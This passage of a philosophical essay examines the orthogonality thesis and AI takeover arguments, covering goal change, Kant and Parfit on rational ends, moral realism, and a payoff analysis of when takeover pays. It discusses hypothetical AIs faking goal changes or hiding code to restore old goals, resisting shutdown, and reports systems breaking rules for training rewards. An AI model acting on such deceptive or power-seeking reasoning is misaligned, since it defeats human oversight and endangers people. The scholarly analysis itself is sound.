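The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not look beyond its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". This answer makes it true by definition that a paperclip maximiser would not change its goal for such a reason, but it does not show that anyone could build a highly intelligent machine that fits the definition. Häggström later admits that his answer is somewhat circular.

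The argument is most convincing for a system that has one clear final goal and judges everything by it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that biological intelligence is not organised this way, and that having many values helps an intelligent system stay adaptable in an unpredictable world. It also points out that AI systems learn from texts that express many different human values. A system with many values could question any one of them in light of the others, as the shopkeeper could question earning a living because she also cared about her friends. But its values might not include concern for people. Reflection might also end without a decision. *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* suggests that a superintelligence might be unable to act at all because the goals it had adopted conflicted.

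Häggström regards the human habit of changing goals as a sign of confusion rather than of greater intelligence. He thinks people try one aim after another because they don't know what they ultimately want, if they have final goals at all. He suggests that one of the closest human equivalents to an AI devoted to making paperclips is a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. But if people have no fixed final goals, the only familiar example of general intelligence lacks the feature his argument relies on. Dung offers two replies. The first is that people may have fixed final goals after all, such as basic drives for food and oxygen. The second is that goals and intelligence may be more independent in AI systems than in people, because developers can determine an AI's goals through a process that does not depend on its reasoning.

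The argument also applies only to goal changes that a system chooses. A person can gradually lose interest in a career without deciding to, and developers can retrain an AI or change its goal by accident. Step 4 is therefore only a claim about what a paperclip maker would decide.

### When a system would rewrite its own goal

Step 3 has exceptions. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker, can read its goal from its code, and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker rewrites its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips. Häggström notes that this depends on how the machine makes decisions, since functional decision theory, which is controversial, seems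 to imply that agents should not give in to such threats.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) work through many such cases in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They conclude that three conditions usually have to hold before an AI will want to change its final goal: it must expect the change to help it achieve its old goal, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its goal at least partly.

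Promises are the simplest case. Suppose Alice's help would gain an AI 10 paperclips, and the AI promises her a reward that would use up 2. Once she has helped, the AI does better by breaking its promise (10 paperclips instead of 8). Alice foresees this and does not help, so the AI gets nothing. Now suppose the AI visibly changes its goal so that breaking a promise is as bad for it as losing 5 paperclips. Once Alice has helped, the AI would score 5 by breaking its promise and 8 by keeping it. Alice can see that it will keep the promise, so she helps. The AI gets 8 paperclips instead of none, so the change was worthwhile by its old goal.

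The same logic can produce stranger goals. An AI that wants paperclips and expects enemies might come to hate green ones and say so publicly. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, and these would still count towards its original goal. A series of changes can also leave an AI with a goal it would never have agreed to at the start. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that each agree to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks but detests paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. Because they now value both products equally, the extra thumbtacks would make up for the lost paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips, although each change seemed sensible at the time.

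No AI in these cases discovers that its goal is not worth pursuing, so the cases give little support to Müller and Cannon, whose argument requires reflection to lead an AI away from goals that would harm people. The cases do show that intelligence and final goals are not fully independent in every environment. Miller and colleagues therefore distinguish a strong orthogonality thesis, on which almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in any environment, from a weak one, on which almost every combination is possible in *some* environment. Their cases are counterexamples only to the strong thesis.

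These exceptions might protect people while an AI is still weak. In a story that opens the paper, a paperclip maker of roughly human intelligence realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It changes its goal to give real weight to their wishes, and later to everyone's welfare, and when it becomes powerful enough to kill everyone, it no longer wants to. But the AI would have served its original goal even better by faking the change, or by hiding a program that restored the old goal later, so the protection works only if people can tell a real change from a fake one. According to Miller and colleagues, an AI that is by far the most powerful agent no longer has these reasons to change its goal, because it doesn't have to worry about how others treat it. An AI that was sure it could overcome human resistance would be in that position.

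### If intelligence means only finding means to a goal

The other way to repair the argument is to use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense in both premises. Premise 2 is then plausible, but Müller and Cannon doubt premise 1. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, finds winning moves far better than any person can, but it poses no threat to anyone. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, or even about what the pieces look like.

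To become a threat, such a program would have to deal with the frame problem in its most general sense, which Müller and Cannon describe as the problem of specifying what is relevant in a given situation. Suppose a fire alarm goes off during a chess tournament. The rules of chess don't mention fire alarms, and nobody could list in advance everything that might interrupt a game. A player who checked every fact about the room before each move would never move. Yet people usually see at once that the alarm matters and the colour of the curtains doesn't.

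Müller and Cannon point out that Omohundro's chess-playing machine becomes dangerous because it can think about more than which chess moves to make. They regard this ability as a mark of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a young child does something similar when she decides that they should both enjoy themselves and lets the child win.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference between the two meanings of intelligence with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders and stay alive, and his problem remains much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the situation changes, and she may realise that she should lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think that an AI would need to be like the general to threaten humanity. But if it can redefine its problem as she does, they see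 no reason why it could not also question its final goal.

AlphaGo's harmlessness is weak evidence for Müller and Cannon's doubt about premise 1. Like Deep Blue, AlphaGo would score low on Legg and Hutter's measure, so it is not very intelligent even in the instrumental sense. Müller and Cannon consider this answer and ask how such a program would ever begin to consider other environments. That is a serious engineering question, but the number of situations a system can handle is separate from its willingness to give up its final goal. A system could be very flexible in how it pursues a goal without being willing to change that goal.

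### What a Go machine could think

Müller and Cannon support their charge with an imaginary machine called AlphaGo+++, which is superintelligent in the instrumental sense and wants to win at Go. People who warn of superintelligence, they suggest, assume that some thoughts are accessible to the machine and others are not. Their two lists include these:

| Supposedly accessible | Supposedly not accessible |
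|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery |
| I can't win if someone turns me off | I am responsible for what I do |
| The more I dominate the world, the better my chances | World domination may cause suffering and violate people's rights |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances | Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal |

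The second list also includes the thoughts that some things matter more than winning at Go, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, and that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. Müller and Cannon say the line between the lists "seems to be arbitrary".

Häggström replies that "accessible" has two senses. A thought is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. Every thought on both lists is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because people can consider them all. But some thoughts may not be strongly accessible to it, because greater intelligence makes it harder to reach false conclusions. For example, a superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would not conclude that it is.

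Häggström then argues that some thoughts on the second list are false from the machine's point of view. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing all humans has zero utility as long as the number of wins stays the same. Müller and Cannon could answer that they meant something else by the term, such as a world with more suffering and less pleasure. Häggström agrees that the machine could work out that killing everyone would make the world worse in that sense. But it could know this and still care only about Go, unless some moral truths motivate every sufficiently intelligent mind, a possibility he takes seriously.

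The lists therefore mix up what the machine can believe with what would affect its actions. For example, Müller and Cannon put on the second list the thought that stabbing a human hurts them and that the machine should therefore avoid it. The machine could know that stabbing a human hurts them without accepting that it should avoid doing so. The thought about consistent goals, however, would matter even to a machine that only wanted to win, since it could waste its efforts if its plans worked against each other.

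The thoughts on the first list affect what the machine does because they bear on its chances of winning. So the division between the lists is not arbitrary, but it depends on which thoughts give this machine a reason to act, not on which thoughts it can have.

### Whether questioning means leads to questioning ends

The same distinction helps to answer the argument about the general. A Go machine that widens its view beyond the board takes into account other things that affect its chances of winning. These can include its opponent, the power supply, and anyone who could cut off the power. They do not include whether winning is worthwhile, because that has no effect on its chances.

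The general gives up a battle to win the war, so she revises an instrumental goal and keeps her final one. She could question the war itself only if she already cared about something else, such as the lives of her soldiers. Similarly, the adult who lets a child win already cares whether the child has fun. Neither case shows that someone who considers more and more means must eventually question their ends.

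Häggström goes further and claims that all intelligence is instrumental. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, and he points out that even the captured paperclip maker used its ability to reflect on its goal to get more paperclips. If he is right, both premises can use the same meaning. Müller and Cannon can respond that general intelligence also includes a tendency to give up goals that reflection shows to be bad. But this tendency is not one of the abilities that would make an AI hard to control, so a machine with all the same abilities but without the tendency would be just as dangerous, however general intelligence is defined.

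Müller and Cannon could still be right that the abilities and the tendency go together in practice. A system that learns from human writing how to see a problem in a wider context might also learn the human habit of asking whether a goal is worthwhile. This would be a discovery about how AI systems develop, since it does not follow from the meaning of "intelligence". Müller and Cannon allow for a continuum of kinds of intelligence and say there may be technical ways to build something in between.

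### How strong a thesis the argument needs

The argument for takeover risk doesn't need the claim that *any* goal can go with any level of intelligence. Dung notes that this may be stronger than the claim that a superintelligence could have bad goals, which is the one that matters. If every superintelligence would eventually give up counting sand but some would keep a desire for power, the orthogonality thesis would be false and people would still be in danger. Nor does the argument need the claim that superintelligent AI *would* be out of control, because a real chance would be enough. A more careful version might go like this:

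1. People may build an AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually all domains of interest, and they may be unable to control it.
2. There is a real chance that such an AI would have a final goal that leaves out human welfare, and would keep it.
3. For many goals of this kind, it would have reason to take control from people.
4. Therefore there is a real chance that it would try, and it might succeed.

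This version refers only to abilities, so it does not switch between two meanings of "intelligence". Doubts about whether an AI would keep a harmful goal now apply to premise 2. They lower the probability of a harmful goal, but not necessarily to zero. Suppose a superintelligence has a 1 in 2 chance of escaping control and a 9 in 10 chance of reaching a harmless goal through reflection. If the two are independent, the chance of an uncontrolled superintelligence with a harmful goal is 1/2 × 1/10, or 5%. Müller and Cannon conclude by admitting that they could be wrong. They say the risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake, and accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

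The new version creates a problem for those who warn of a takeover, because the orthogonality thesis does very little to support premise 2. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes three claims made under that name. The first is that a highly intelligent AI with almost any motivation is *possible*. The second is that there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly. The third and boldest is that intelligence and motivation are almost entirely unrelated, so that AI is almost certain to be unfriendly. The post argues that Bostrom and Armstrong defend only the first, but that people often treat their arguments as support for the others. In an informal poll about what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 people chose an answer saying that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. However, the sample was tiny, and a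 differently worded poll suggested the opposite.

The post also lists reasons why intelligent AI might tend to have decent goals. Almost no developers want to wipe out the world, and it may be hard for an AI to understand social behaviour without acquiring some genuine sense of social responsibility. Dung discusses a related suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton, that learning to respond to moral considerations may be closely connected to learning to respond to other features of the world. If so, highly intelligent AI might usually have decent goals, though exceptions would be possible. This would be a serious objection to premise 2, unlike the mere fact that people can reflect on their goals.

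Dung's evidence on the other side comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns to get as much reward as possible. Developers choose what to reward and can train a system to excel at earning almost any kind of reward, including points in a trivial video game. This suggests that skill does not depend on having a sensible goal. But the evidence is limited, because a system may learn a different goal from the one its developers reward, and a game requires far less ability than a takeover would. Dung leaves open whether rewarding almost anything could produce a system that handles a wide range of complex real-world tasks, or whether only certain rewards would work. If only certain rewards would work, such broad ability would indirectly limit the goals a system could have.

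## Whether a final goal can itself be unintelligent

A paperclip maker that judges every goal by how many paperclips it would produce will find nothing wrong with making paperclips. A critic who calls the goal itself stupid, rather than the machine's plans for achieving it, needs a standard that applies to the machine whatever it wants. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reason provides such a standard. Even if it does, a machine could perhaps fall short of it and still be very good at everything a takeover requires.

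### Hume and Kant on ends

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40, Book 2, Part 3, Section 3), held that reason can criticise beliefs and plans but not ultimate desires. He argued that a belief represents the world as being a certain way, so it is false if the world is different. Because a feeling does not represent anything, it cannot be true or false. Hume compared being angry to being thirsty, ill or more than five feet tall.

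Hume allowed two exceptions, both involving false beliefs. A paperclip maker might want to dig up a hill because it wrongly thinks the hill contains iron, or it might choose a smelting method that doesn't work. Correcting these beliefs would change its plans, but it would still want paperclips. Without such a mistake, he wrote, it is not contrary to reason "to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He was not recommending this preference. He thought morality rests on feeling, so someone with this preference would lack ordinary human sympathy but would not have made an error in reasoning.

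Immanuel Kant argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that some requirements of reason do not depend on what anyone wants. The advice "if you want paperclips, get steel" applies only to people who want paperclips, but a moral rule applies to every rational being. One of Kant's tests is whether a person could want everyone to act on the same principle. A borrower who promises repayment without intending it fails this test, because if everyone did this, lenders would stop believing such promises. Kant also held that nobody may treat people merely as means. A machine that turned people into raw material would break this rule, so on Kant's view its conduct would be contrary to reason even if it pursued its goal effectively.

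Kant therefore gives critics of the paperclip maker the standard they need, but he did not think intelligent beings always meet it. He wrote near the start of the *Groundwork* that intelligence and self-control can do great harm in someone without a good will, and that a cool head makes a scoundrel more dangerous. Müller and Cannon are right to add the word "presumed" when they mention the Kantian thesis that more intelligent beings would automatically be more ethical. The paperclip maker's goal is not irrational if Hume is right, and even if Kant is right that what it does to people is irrational, it might still do it.

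### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

A goal might also be irrational for reasons that have nothing to do with harming others. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a man who cares about the pleasures and pains of every day in his future except Tuesdays. If he has to choose between a very painful operation on Tuesday and a slightly painful one on Wednesday, he chooses Tuesday. He knows that it will hurt more and that he will mind the pain as much as anyone when the day comes, but he doesn't care beforehand. The man has no false beliefs, so on Hume's view reason could not correct his preference. Parfit thought the preference was plainly irrational, because the fact that a pain will occur on a Tuesday is no reason to ignore it.

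In an interview, Parfit (1995) compared this imaginary attitude to the common habit of putting off an ordeal even though the delay will make it worse. The extra pain is a reason not to postpone the ordeal, and moving it further into the future does not justify the delay, because it will be no less painful when it comes. Parfit wanted to show that people can have reasons that do not depend on their desires. Chappell, in *Parfit's Ethics*, describes objectivity in ethics and practical rationality as one of Parfit's central concerns.

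The philosopher Sharon Street defended the man in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that criticises her argument, she considers two ways to fill in the details. If he starts to care about the pain when Tuesday begins, he is in conflict with himself, because on Monday he arranges an agonising operation for Tuesday and on Tuesday he tries to escape it. He might pay £10 on Monday to move the operation from Wednesday to Tuesday and another £10 on Tuesday to move it back, spending £20 to end up where he started.

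Street also imagines a man called Indy, who stays indifferent to pain throughout Tuesday. Because of some strange evolutionary history, he becomes detached from his pain every Tuesday, much as a Buddhist monk might when walking on hot coals. Indy's attitudes never conflict, and he hardly suffers on Tuesdays, so it seems sensible for him to have his operation then.

The blog post objects that Indy is avoiding suffering in the ordinary way, since pain on a Tuesday feels different to him. It proposes a test in which he must choose between two things a machine could do to him. It could cause him intense suffering on a Tuesday, after making him believe it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself, or moderate suffering on a real Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he is not really indifferent to Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer seems reasonable.

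This is a good objection to using Indy to defend Parfit's man. But the claim that choosing the intense suffering would be irrational still rests on intuition, as the post acknowledges. A follower of Hume could find the choice bizarre and still deny that it involves any mistake.

Even if Parfit is right about his example, it does not show that the paperclip maker is irrational. The man seems irrational largely because he hates the thought of future pain on six days of the week and can't explain what is different about the seventh. A paperclip maker wants the same thing every day, and it has no wider concern that would make its devotion to paperclips look like an arbitrary exception. Parfit could still say that it ignores something that matters, such as the suffering of the people it harms, but that would be a failure to respond to good reasons rather than an inconsistency in its desires.

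### Bostrom on intelligence and rationality

Discussing Parfit's example in his 2012 paper, Bostrom pointed out that the orthogonality thesis is about intelligence, not rationality, because some philosophers use "rational" in a sense that requires sensible goals. He did not say whether Parfit was right to call the man irrational. The man could be irrational and still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. He might, for example, find the best surgeon in the country for his agonising Tuesday operation and negotiate a good price. Similarly, a paperclip maker could be irrational by Kant's standard and still outwit everyone who tried to stop it.

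The orthogonality thesis can therefore be true even if some final goals are irrational, and people can have reason to worry about a takeover without first refuting Kant or Parfit. Calling a machine irrational would not make it any less capable, though a critic may still feel that Bostrom won the argument by choosing a convenient definition.

Bostrom's distinction does not settle whether anyone could build such a machine. The ability to respond to good reasons may be like colour vision, which a brilliant physicist can lack. Or it may be more like memory, without which a person would be bad at almost every kind of planning. Bostrom's position requires that at least some possible machines could plan well without this ability.

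As Häggström accepts, a superintelligence would by definition also excel at ethical reasoning. A superintelligent paperclip maker would then be better than any human philosopher at working out what is right. Whether this would protect anyone depends on what morality is and how moral knowledge affects behaviour.

### What it would take for intelligence to guarantee good conduct

Häggström identifies three conditions that would all have to hold before high intelligence could guarantee moral behaviour:

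1. There are objective moral truths, as moral realism claims.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He argues that a paperclip maker would usually keep its goal, but this argument mostly fails if all three conditions hold, because discovering the moral truth would make the machine give up paperclips. He doubts that all three hold but does not rule it out.

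Many philosophers accept the condition about moral truths. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 26% favoured anti-realism. This makes the condition hard to dismiss, although a majority of experts can be wrong about a question that no experiment can settle. Häggström mentions Simon Blackburn, who is as sure as any realist that it is wrong to stomp on babies but thinks that the words "it is true that" add nothing to this judgement. On a view like Blackburn's, strongly condemning the paperclip maker doesn't imply that there is a further fact that would change the machine's mind.

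Experience offers some support for the condition about finding moral truths. People who reason better in general might be expected to reason better about morality too. Dung cites Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. But the Nazis persecuted many of these scientists for being Jewish, so their opposition did not require unusual moral insight. Two German winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were committed Nazis. All these people also had human feelings and a human upbringing, so the observation is weak evidence about a mind with neither.

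If a system predicts an eclipse for the wrong day, observation will reveal the error, but it is also much less clear what would correct a system that reached the wrong conclusion about cruelty. Street argued in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. It favours attitudes that help creatures survive and reproduce, whether or not those attitudes match any independent moral truth, so if people have found such truths, realists need to explain how. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say it is philosophically contested whether sufficiently intelligent creatures would converge on certain moral insights.

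The condition about acting on moral knowledge is a demanding form of moral internalism, the view that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected. On this view, someone who sincerely judges that she ought to help a stranger must have at least some motivation to help. In the survey Dung cites, about 41% of the specialists accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% accepted or leaned towards the opposite view, externalism. If opinions on realism and internalism were independent, about 27% would favour both (65% of 41%). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the true figure lower.

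Most forms of internalism would not ensure that a superintelligence acted on its moral judgements. Many internalists think only that a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Many also accept that other motives can outweigh a moral one. If a machine gave a weight of 1 to its judgement that killing is wrong and a weight of 1,000 to paperclips, its moral judgement would motivate it but rarely change what it did.

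Dung argues that even strong internalism, without these qualifications, would not make people safe. He discusses amoralists, who understand moral theory very well but don't care about being moral. An amoralist could be a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice but feels no motivation to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such people could exist, but deny that they make genuine moral judgements. When an amoralist says that killing is wrong, she may mean only that other people call it wrong, or she may not fully grasp the moral concept.

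The same applies to a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but it doesn't rule out such a machine, which Dung describes as "not comforting."

His argument shows that the conditions about finding moral truths and acting on them are in tension. If moral knowledge requires only being able to give the right answers, a superintelligence could probably acquire it but might not act on it. If moral knowledge also requires caring, anyone who has it will be motivated to act on it, but intelligence alone may not be enough to acquire it. To guarantee good conduct, a defender of the tall order has to show that intelligence leads to moral knowledge that includes caring, and that this motivation would outweigh all others.

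An AI might also become benevolent in ways that do not depend on moral truths. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways this could happen: kindness might serve the system's other goals, kindness might become a lasting disposition, or the system might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that greater intelligence is unlikely to make a system reliably benevolent in any of these ways unless people design it to be.

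Other possibilities lie between complete freedom of goals and a single moral truth that every intelligent mind obeys. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea that a reflective AI might settle on one of a limited number of final goals. Which one it reached would depend on the goal it started with, as rain falling on different sides of a ridge ends up in different rivers. Engineers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis suggests, and they would need to find out which starting goals led to good outcomes.

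### Whether a moral machine would spare humanity

Even if a superintelligence were perfectly moral, people might not survive. Hedonistic utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. If this view is true, the superintelligence might try to turn as much matter as possible into what Bostrom calls hedonium, whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are almost certainly far from that arrangement, so, as Häggström points out, the machine would have a moral reason to replace them.

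Bostrom suggested a compromise for people who could choose the machine's values. They could set aside a preserve for humans, perhaps the Milky Way, and let the machine turn almost everything else in the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, into hedonium. But a machine bound to follow the moral truth might not be able to adopt this compromise, because turning the preserve into hedonium too would create more pleasure.

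Müller and Cannon reply that if human extinction were the ethically best outcome, calling it a "risk" would go against the spirit of the word. Dung says people probably ought not to resist in that case. These are reasonable views about how people should judge such an outcome, but they don't make a takeover less likely. If people wanted to live and a machine overruled them for the sake of hedonium, it would still have taken control against their wishes.

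People would fare better under other moral theories. If Kant was right that nobody may use people merely as means, a moral machine could not turn them into something else, however much pleasure this would produce. People who expect a superintelligence to be safe because it will discover the moral truth are therefore also assuming that they would be happy with that truth.

### Whether intelligence needs values

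Dung argues that refuting the orthogonality thesis requires showing that a system cannot have or learn certain problem-solving abilities without particular final goals. Francis Heylighen comes closer to meeting this challenge than philosophers who appeal to moral truth do. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026, he argues that intelligence and values evolved together and that separating them would make a system much less intelligent.

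Heylighen's argument starts with simple creatures. An animal that relied on natural selection alone to correct its diet would die of its first serious mistake, so animals have evolved internal signals that stop them beforehand. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, Heylighen calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors", because they partly substitute for natural selection by acting before it does. More complex animals have further layers of selectors that respond to more distant dangers and opportunities. A person who has felt thorns can imagine the pain of stepping into a bush and walk around it.

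The selectors also determine what a creature notices. Eyes and brains focus on food, threats and obstacles, and largely ignore the rest. Heylighen thinks any intelligence in the real world needs a filter like this to escape the frame problem. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game can unfold in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities, and no agent could check them all.

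Heylighen makes a similar argument about language models. They learn from human writing which continuations are plausible, and human values affect what is plausible. A model will almost certainly complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is..." with a condemnation. It will not propose using human flesh when asked to design an efficient paperclip factory, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models. He thinks forcing one to maximise paperclips would make it less creative and bring back the frame problem.

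The argument gives good reason to doubt that an effective paperclip maker could be just a planning program with a single number to maximise. A capable system would need many learned habits of attention and a quick way to detect whether things were going well. But these could all serve one final goal. Animals evolved to taste bitterness because it helps them avoid poison. A paperclip maker might similarly develop something like alarm when its steel ran low and something like curiosity about unfamiliar ores. These responses would direct its attention to whatever affected paperclip production, and none would involve concern for people.

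Chess is also a doubtful example for Heylighen's purpose. The best programs have winning as their only goal, and they beat every human player while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible games, using estimates of which positions look promising. Heylighen can reply that such estimates work for chess but not for the rest of the world. That may be true of chess programs, but it supports the claim that a general system with a single goal is difficult to build, not that it is impossible.

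He also argues that a machine could never remove every obstacle to making paperclips, because the list would include hurricanes, rust, termites and burrowing rodents. That is true, but a takeover would not require removing them all. Human conquerors have never had a complete list of obstacles, and only had to deal with enough of them to defeat their opponents.

Heylighen's argument, like Mitchell's claim that intelligence and values develop together, leaves open the possibility that the values are bad. He writes that natural selection promotes selfishness and explains why people compete for wealth and power. In the creatures he studied, intelligence has developed together with values that sometimes lead to wars and coups. He has a separate reason for not fearing AI, which is that developers and users select AI systems for usefulness, so the systems have no drive to survive or dominate. This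 is a claim about how people currently make AI, and a different process might produce different values. Selecting for usefulness also does not always select for harmlessness. Rendall and colleagues say that, to pursue the rewards used in training, some AI systems have already knowingly broken rules designed to constrain them.

The evolutionary evidence shows that intelligence without a rich set of values would be unusual among evolved creatures, and perhaps hard to produce by training on human writing. Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible in principle, so this evidence doesn't refute it. But the evidence does make the paperclip maker less plausible as a forecast, because a system that learned from people would be more likely to end up with a mixture of human values than with a single pointless goal. That mixture could include kindness, but it could also include ambition, which is common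 in human writing.

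## Whether a takeover would be a good choice by the system's own goals, and what its success would prove

An AI that wanted power or paperclips might still leave people in charge, because it could gain more by living alongside them than by risking a fight. This objection does not depend on intelligent minds having decent goals.

### When an attempt would pay

Suppose, for illustration, that a system values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 and coexistence with people at 0.6. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, or p, so it is better than coexistence only if p is greater than 0.6. A system with a 50% chance of success would be making a mistake by its own standards if it tried, even though it values a successful takeover most.

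More generally, if success is worth S, failure F and coexistence C, an attempt pays only if p is greater than (C − F)/(S − F). Different assumptions about the system and its situation give very different results:

| Situation | Coexistence | Success | Failure | An attempt pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Factories decay without human workers | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | Never pays |
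| Trade with people is very profitable | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| People are about to shut the system down | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure brings a severe punishment | 0.6 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.73 |
| The system's goal is modest | 0.999 | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| The system dislikes lying and violence | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.9 |

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who set out the takeover argument in detail in a 2021 report, discusses this kind of calculation in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He argues that the classic versions of the argument depend heavily on assuming that AIs could take over very easily and in many different ways. If success is almost certain, even a system with little to gain will try. If success is much less likely, the system's choice also depends on how bad failure would be for it and how much it would get from what Carlsmith calls the "best benign alternative". In a comment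 on the post, he adds that people behave similarly, since few devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

### Dependence on human industry

Pinker's article in Popular Science quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagined a superintelligent AI that instantly designs a faster chip to run on but then has to make it. Chip factories use enormous amounts of energy, materials from all over the world, and rooms with airlocks and filters. Naam argued that the physical world would slow down an AI's attempts to improve itself. Pinker concluded more broadly that an AI without human cooperation would be "an impotent brain in a vat". Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* similarly points out that making more of one advanced product requires making more of all its components, and that people have to approve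 the plans and move the materials.

A takeover could be worth much less if the system depended on people. If the factories decayed without human workers and a takeover was worth only 0.5 as a result, the system would do better to coexist even if it was certain to win.

However, a system could take control without killing the workers, and threaten or pay them to keep the factories running. It could also wait. If robots might be able to run the steelworks in 20 years, a patient system would cooperate until then, and its good behaviour would be little evidence of what it would do afterwards. Naam's point is therefore a good reason to doubt that a system that still needs people would suddenly take over, but a much weaker reason to expect permanent peace.

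### Trade, law and punishment

The value of coexistence also depends on what people do. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AIs that are at least as capable as people and whose goals differ from those of their owners. Under current law, such an AI would be a company's property. The company would want to switch it off or reprogram it even if its goals partly matched the company's, because an AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%. An AI that expected this would get very little from staying peaceful. In the calculation above, if coexistence is worth 0, an attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down.

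People could also expect the AI to resist, which would give them a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. The following table gives made-up values for the AI, and the values for people are the same with the roles reversed:

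| | People stay peaceful | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays peaceful | 0.6 | 0 |
| AI attacks | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If people stay peaceful, the AI gets 0.8 by attacking and 0.6 by staying peaceful. If people attack, it gets 0.2 by fighting back and 0 by staying peaceful. So the AI attacks in both cases, and people reason in the same way. Each side ends up with 0.2, although both could have had 0.6.

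Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. People might then offer an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. But billions of ordinary deals could make peace much more valuable to both sides. If trade raises the value of mutual peace from 0.6 to 0.9, the AI no longer gains by attacking peaceful people.

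Trade makes lasting peace possible, but each side must also expect the other not to attack. The AI would still gain by attacking people who were about to attack it (a payoff of 0.2 instead of 0). Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights would not prevent every catastrophic conflict. They think a right not to be shut down would be less useful, partly because people could not credibly promise to keep respecting it as AIs became more capable.

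Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might have something to sell for longer than many expect, even if AIs become better than them at every valuable task. An AI that can design a chip in the time it takes to clean a factory floor has a reason to pay someone else to clean the floor. Economists call this comparative advantage. It shows that the AI can gain more from trading with people than from ignoring them, but not that trading is better for the AI than taking their resources. An AI that makes paperclips, for example, might gain far more by mining the ground under a city than it would save by hiring the people who live there.

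Commenters on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* disagreed about whether an AI would do better by its own goals if it took over. One described the choice as between stealing everyone's property and getting very rich through "compromise, trade, and law". On this view, an AI might decide against an easy takeover because even a small downside could outweigh the extra benefit. Another commenter expected the AI's values to overlap so little with human values that the peaceful alternative would be worth almost nothing to it. For Bostrom's paperclip maker, which wants to fill growing portions of space with factories, a generous share of the Earth's steel might be worth far less than 0.6. The argument for trade is more convincing if a system gets most of what it wants from the first few factories.

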